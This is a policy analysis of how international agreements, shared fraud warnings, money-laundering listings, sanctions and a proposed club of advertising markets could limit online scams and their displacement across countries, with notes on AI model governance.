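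The EU's AI Act contains some duties that can change products worldwide and others that providers can easily meet in Europe alone. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and changes they make during training are likely to reach users everywhere. But a provider can easily limit to European users the notice that they are talking to a machine. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. A provider could do this only for European users, but the Act also covers systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it. Since a provider can't know where a video will end up, marking everything may be safer.

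A version of an AI model with safeguards only for users in one country would do very little to prevent fraud there. Advertiser verification is based on the location of the person who sees the ad, who is the potential victim. The user of an AI model is the scammer, who may be in Cambodia writing to someone in Germany. A filter that applies only to users in Germany wouldn't affect that scammer, and a scammer in Germany could avoid it by using a VPN or a reseller to appear to be elsewhere. A government that wants AI safeguards to protect its residents therefore has to regulate what the provider does for users everywhere.

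A provider's third option is to withhold a model from the market. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence for those that can interpret images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The models were open-weight, so a scammer in Cambodia could still download them and use them against Europeans.

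## Agreements between governments and companies

A country acting alone can set conditions for platforms that want to sell ads there, but it can't arrest a scammer abroad or make another government protect its own residents. It needs agreements for that. Four kinds are relevant to fraud: treaties on criminal law, schemes for sharing warnings, public lists of countries with weak controls, and agreements among large markets to adopt the same rule. An agreement can reduce displacement by widening coverage, by speeding up the response when scammers move, or by putting those who stay out at a disadvantage.

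| Form | Who joins | What members must do | Who checks | What happens to those outside | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal-law treaty | Governments | Outlaw the same crimes and help foreign investigators | Other members, without penalties | They get less help from foreign police | One study of attacks on computers |
| Shared warnings | Companies and public agencies | Little that is binding | Nobody independent | They miss the warnings | Participants' own counts of removed accounts |
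| Listing | Nearly all governments | Pass and enforce laws against money laundering | Officials from other countries | Countries that fall short lose payments and investment | Studies of money flows, not of fraud |
| Club of ad markets | Governments of large markets | Apply the same rule to ads | Not settled | They may receive displaced ads | None, since no such club exists |

### Treaties that help police work together

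Hui and colleagues linked the Budapest Convention to fewer attacks on computers in the countries that enforced it. In June 2026 the treaty had 82 parties and 13 more countries had invitations to join, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Candidates must have suitable laws and safeguards, and every existing party must agree to admit them, as Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) explain in *From Budapest to Hanoi*. China, India and Russia have not joined, nor have Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which host many of the largest scam compounds.

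The treaty has influenced the laws of more countries than have joined it. By December 2025, 164 countries had used it as a guide for their own legislation, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*. But copying the treaty's definition of computer fraud does not oblige a country to tell a foreign detective who owns an account.

The Council of Europe's *T-CY assessment report* (2014), based on replies from 42 countries, found that even between members, formal requests for evidence were so slow and laborious that police often abandoned investigations. Responses took 6 to 24 months, according to Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a law firm's summary. Police forces exchanged information informally 10 to 50 times as often as they made formal requests, but courts in many countries couldn't accept that information as evidence. Countries also varied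 widely in how often they used formal requests. Romania sent 284 in 2012, while Japan sent one in 2013.

These figures are old, and members now have contact points for urgent cooperation, which the Council of Europe describes as heavily used. Still, a scam ad may run for only a few hours. Evidence obtained through a treaty a year later can help convict an organiser, but it can't stop a campaign from moving to another country.

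A second protocol to the Budapest Convention would let police ask a company in another member country directly for a customer's identity, which is the data police request most often. It needs five ratifications to take effect. Fifty-two countries had signed it by June 2026, but only four (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia) had ratified it.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime could raise coverage much more, because any UN member can join. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it by early December 2026, though not the United States. Only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam.

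The signatories include Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and the Philippines, as well as Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Peru, where police have found scam operations run by foreigners. Madagascar and Timor-Leste signed in September 2026, according to updates to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Myanmar isn't in the database's list of signatories or those updates. If the signatories ratify the convention, a gang fleeing one of them will have fewer places to go where the government has no duty to cooperate. Police in those countries may still not act, because officials who warn a compound before a raid can also delay a foreign request. Vietnam has declared that it will extradite people under the convention only to countries that also treat it as a legal basis for extradition.

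The UN text's provisions suit online fraud fairly well. They cover deceiving people about facts so that they do something they otherwise wouldn't, as a fake investment adviser does. They also require countries to be able to freeze and confiscate criminal assets, which the Budapest Convention does not. Critics told the negotiators that the fraud article was so broad it might also apply to security researchers who use deception to test a company's defences.

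The main objections concern human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), which 19 organisations signed, points out that members must gather and share electronic evidence for any "serious crime", meaning one that carries at least four years in prison under domestic law. In some countries, such crimes include criticism of the government, investigative journalism and same-sex relationships. The statement also objects that members cannot suspend a country that systematically abuses the system.

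Supporters can point to an article, absent from earlier UN crime treaties, that forbids reading the treaty as permission to suppress free expression. Iran forced seven votes to try to remove safeguards, and only about twenty countries sided with it each time. Members can also refuse requests that are likely to lead to abuses. That should protect a Vietnamese dissident in Sweden if Swedish officials recognise the danger, but not someone whose own government is willing to help the one pursuing them. The UN human rights office also criticised the treaty for listing possible safeguards but leaving governments to decide when and how to apply them.

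Some governments already want a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to make spreading false information with AI a crime. The proposal could also hold advertising, technical support and payment companies liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft is broader and includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint and want evidence of gaps before countries create new offences.

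Their caution makes sense for AI, since the convention already applies to fraud committed with any technology, including voice cloning. The proposal on advertising companies could do more against displacement, because a platform that moved a suspicious ad from one member country to another would face the same liability there. But a government that can punish both false information and the companies that "should have known" about it could also use those powers against its critics.

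### Sharing warnings about scammers

The Global Signal Exchange is a British non-profit that lets companies and agencies share web addresses, email accounts and other traces of fraud in real time, according to Cifas, one of its members. It began in January 2025, with Google as a co-founder. By mid-2026 it held 1.2 billion of these signals, SecurityBrief US reported. Its attraction is that it is faster than negotiating a data-sharing deal with a single partner, which normally takes two years, "during which the fraud continues", according to Raúl Burgos, a manager at Meta, quoted by Salivio (2026) in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early*.

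Singapore's government technology agency has contributed 180,000 signals linked to real cases and losses. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Meta removed more than 30,000 fraudulent accounts, pages and other items solely because of these signals. When Meta deletes a scammer's page in response to them, people in other countries, such as Brazil, can't see it either. In Meta's tests of advertiser verification, however, ads blocked in Singapore continued to run in other countries.

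A small tip can also expose a large network. Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google used to identify a group operating out of West Africa. The case led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026).

All of these results were reported by the exchange and its members, and the results count removals rather than money saved. Removals are hard to interpret because a scammer can open new accounts. Meta's 30,000 removals are also few compared with the 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres that it says it took down in 2025. The exchange reports that it had flagged all 12 fake World Cup domains that the FBI later named, but Salivio does not say how many harmless sites matched the same search patterns. A better test would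 follow the reported networks for several months and compare complaints about them with complaints about similar networks that nobody had reported.

Coverage is also uneven because members choose who receives their data, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange*, so a warning doesn't automatically reach the country where a gang goes next. A company can use other members' signals without contributing any, although Meta's separate exchange requires partners to share in return, according to the Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*.

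### Voluntary promises in Vienna and Hong Kong

Eleven companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud at a UN fraud summit in Vienna on 16 March 2026. According to Meta (2026), they were Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. Privacy Guides' *Big Tech Creates “Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud”* (2026) noted that Apple did not sign. TikTok and Telegram did not sign either, although Telegram hosts much of the trade in scam tools and labour.

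The *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) describes itself as voluntary, and a platform that doesn't sign loses only the good publicity. Signatories promise to ban scams in their terms of use, enforce those terms promptly, give police a way to report suspected scams, and share information. They also "should promote risk-based, proportionate verification mechanisms", which Meta can do without verifying every advertiser. The accord sets no deadlines or numerical targets and provides for no audits or penalties.

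The agreement also calls on governments to protect companies from liability when they act against scams in good faith, and on payment services to put more obstacles in users' way than social networks do. There is a reasonable case for both, since a company that fears lawsuits from wrongly blocked customers may block too little, and a bank can stop a payment that a social network never sees. But both would leave more of the responsibility with non-signatories.

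The accord might still lead more companies to exchange warnings. But it can't be credited with the removals based on Singapore's data, because they ended the month before it existed.

Hong Kong's experience suggests that a voluntary agreement can cover less than binding rules would. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that "skillful negotiations" had led Hong Kong to relax rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. According to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management, Meta had instead helped the financial regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter and had coordinated with Google to present a "united front". The lobbyist wrote that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development."

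Google replied that it had signed voluntarily, after dealing directly with the regulators, because it thought the charter would benefit customers. Google had less to lose from verification, since it said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. The regulators said verification was "one of many ways" to protect investors and that platforms should do more to detect and remove fraud. They didn't answer questions about Meta, and said they had no power to impose advertiser verification themselves.

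That last point makes it harder to say what Hong Kong gave up. If a binding rule would have needed action by another authority, the charter may have delayed the rule without replacing it. The lobbyist also had a motive to present the result as a victory. But even the regulators did not name anything the charter had changed, and a government that has just welcomed a voluntary scheme will usually want to see how it works before passing a law.

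### Lists of weak jurisdictions and sanctions

The international system against money laundering is a tougher model. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards for detecting dirty money, and teams of officials from other countries evaluate how well each government meets them. FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" until they carry out an agreed plan. It asks governments to take stronger precautions in dealings with the few countries on its blacklist.

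Most of the pressure on grey-listed countries comes from banks and investors. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records of international bank transfers and found that these countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listing may not explain all of this large drop, because countries are often listed when their institutions are already in trouble, which may also have driven investors away.

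Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries were quicker than others to outlaw the financing of terrorism. But passing a law is easier than applying it to powerful people. Scam compounds flourished in Cambodia while it was on the FATF grey list, from February 2019 to February 2023. FATF was judging the country's controls on money laundering, and was satisfied with them while many compounds were still operating.

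A list aimed at fraud would need to measure other things, such as how quickly a country's banks freeze an account after a foreign request and whether prosecutors charge the owners of compounds. It would share the main side effect of FATF's list, which is that banks wanting to avoid trouble may refuse all customers from a listed country, including charities and migrant workers sending money home. Listed countries tend to be poor, so much of the harm would fall on people who have never defrauded anyone, while gangs that already take payment in cryptocurrency might be barely affected.

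Sanctions on named people and companies are more precise. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, which they accused of running scam compounds, and its chairman, Chen Zhi. American prosecutors also sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The group denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

The sanctions may have persuaded Cambodia that protecting Chen was no longer in its interest, but China was also pursuing him, and Cambodia's wider crackdown had begun three months before the sanctions. The case therefore doesn't show what sanctions achieve without pressure from a powerful neighbour.

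Sanctions and similar measures can also cause displacement. In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed cutting off Huione Group, another Cambodian company, from American banks. Later that month, Telegram closed the channels of Huione's online marketplace, where scammers bought stolen data and money-laundering services. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic found that many users moved to a competing marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a stake. As with the booters, taking down one supplier seems to work best when the authorities are ready to act against its successor.

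### A common rule for large ad markets

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a common carbon price should put a tariff on imports from countries outside the group. In his model, without a penalty for outsiders, the only coalitions that last are those that do very little, because each country would rather let the others pay for cutting emissions. A small tariff is enough to sustain a large club that makes substantial cuts.

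Governments could form a similar club for advertising. Each member would require platforms to verify every advertiser and to reject any advertiser refused in another member country. This would extend the rules of Taiwan and Singapore to a much larger share of the people scammers can reach.

An invented example shows how much the number of member countries matters. Suppose a scammer can reach victims in ten ad markets of equal size and can spend at most $10,000 a month, which the ad system divides equally among the markets. In any market, victims lose $3,000 to the first $1,000 of ads and $2,000 to the second. A third $1,000 would bring in less than it cost, so the scammer wouldn't spend it. The rule stops all of the scammer's ads in member countries, and the blocked money moves to other markets whenever that is profitable.

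| Share of victims in member countries | Fall in losses there | Change elsewhere | Leakage rate | Losses worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | $30,000 |
| 20% | $6,000 | +$4,000 | 67% | $28,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | +$10,000 | 67% | $25,000 |
| 80%, if the scammer continues | $24,000 | +$4,000 | 17% | $10,000 |
| 80%, if the scammer quits | $24,000 | −$6,000 | −25% | $0 |

Covering half of the victims prevents only a sixth of the losses, because the scammer can move all the blocked ad spending to the other five markets. At 80% coverage, the scammer can profitably move only $2,000 of the blocked $8,000 to the two remaining markets, and doesn't spend the rest. The scammer then spends $4,000 on ads and takes $10,000 from victims. If callers, software and other shared costs come to $8,000 a month, the operation loses $2,000 and the scammer gives up. At 50% coverage, it would still make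 a $7,000 profit.

The benefits arrive late in this example because nothing else limits the scammer. If the second $1,000 spent in each market brought in less than $1,000, the scammer would not move any money, and even a club with 20% of the victims would reduce losses by 20%.

A large club is more realistic than the number of countries in the world might suggest, because Europe and North America together bring in well over half of Meta's revenue, though their share of potential victims may be smaller. Platforms could also prepare quickly, since Meta's staff estimated that the company could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. If members started on the same day, scammers could not move from one member country to the next as each introduced verification. One obstacle is the platforms' resistance. A Meta strategy document from 2024 called a duty to verify all advertisers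 worldwide a "black swan", an improbable but catastrophic event.

#### Who would free-ride

At 50% coverage, each outside market in the example loses $5,000 a month, up from the original $3,000, and could reduce that loss to zero by joining. The displaced ads therefore give outside markets a reason to join, as Nordhaus's tariff does, but the losses fall on fraud victims rather than exporters, so nobody should choose displacement as a penalty.

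Once the club is large enough to make the scammer quit, countries outside it can free-ride. The two countries outside the 80% club lose nothing, even though they check nobody. Members still have a reason to stay. If one left, the scammer could make $1,000 a month from three open markets, and people in the country that left would lose $5,000. A government would leave only if it valued the savings from dropping the rule at more than $5,000.

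The problem is worse for investigations and shared warnings. When Singapore documents a gang's accounts, everyone the gang targets benefits, but Singapore pays the staff. In countries that host compounds, by contrast, local landlords and officials earn money from the gangs, and most of the victims are abroad. Ad verification in other countries gives these hosts no reason to act. Sanctions or listing may be the only part of an agreement that penalizes them for staying out.

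#### Members that can't enforce the rule

Countries that adopt the same rule can differ in their ability to enforce it. Suppose two of the eight members in the 80% club pass the law but have no staff to enforce it, so platforms ignore it there. The scammer now has four open markets and takes $20,000 a month, for a profit of $4,000. Worldwide losses are $20,000 instead of zero, even though the club still officially covers 80% of the victims. An independent body could discover this quickly by trying to place test ads in each member country, as Horwitz did.

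Wealthier members could pay for the missing staff, but they have little financial reason to, because the six countries that enforce the rule lose no money to these ads whether or not they pay. The case for aid is that their rule sent some of the ads to the other four. It would make sense to start paying before the rule takes effect, while the most exposed countries can still prepare. Displaced ads are most likely to go to countries that the same campaigns already target, so platforms could identify those countries from the campaigns' existing budgets.

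Identity checks would be a modest part of the cost. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, so checking 50,000 would cost at least $1 million, and a rule could require the platform to pay. Poorer countries may need funding for these checks less than they need software that scans ads in local languages, people who can help traders without formal documents, and police who can respond to foreign requests at night. The Council of Europe already helps countries set up contact points and train investigators under the Budapest Convention. Using such aid to offset displaced fraud is untested.

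### Certifying countries' control of AI

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a club with much stronger penalties. A new international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, if their rules and enforcement met minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries specialised chips and other inputs for AI. The proposal's models include FATF and the UN agencies that oversee aviation and shipping.

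Such a club could reach high coverage with few members, because a handful of countries develop the most capable models. The penalty could also be severe, since more and more products involve AI at some stage. But a ban would be hard to maintain against a country as important to world trade as China or the United States. Customs officers also can't tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a part.

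For fraud, high coverage would achieve less with AI models than with ad markets. An ad market outside a club exposes only its own residents, but one good model from an uncertified country can help scammers defraud people anywhere. Open-weight models that scammers have already downloaded would keep working even after every developer's country had joined. Even perfect control of hosted models would do little to protect the victims of a scam team whose open-weight model is nearly as good. Certification makes more sense for misuse that requires future models more capable than those anyone can download today.

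The agreements AI companies have signed are much milder. Several signatories of the industry accord, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, develop AI models, so their promise to prohibit scams in their usage policies covers chatbots as well as ads. Anthropic and the Chinese developers haven't signed. OpenAI was banning scam networks well before the accord, so it is unclear what the promise adds.

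The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it has a firmer basis because developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. Ordinary fraud is not on the list, although a model that could persuade thousands of people to hand over their savings might fall under harmful manipulation.

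Sharing information about banned users may be more useful against fraud than either document's general promises. OpenAI found the Poipet group through a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic warned other AI companies about the dating studio that was using their models. A common duty to pass on such warnings would make it harder for a banned group to open an account with another provider. It would also require rules on evidence and appeals, since a mistaken warning could cut an honest customer off from every major model.
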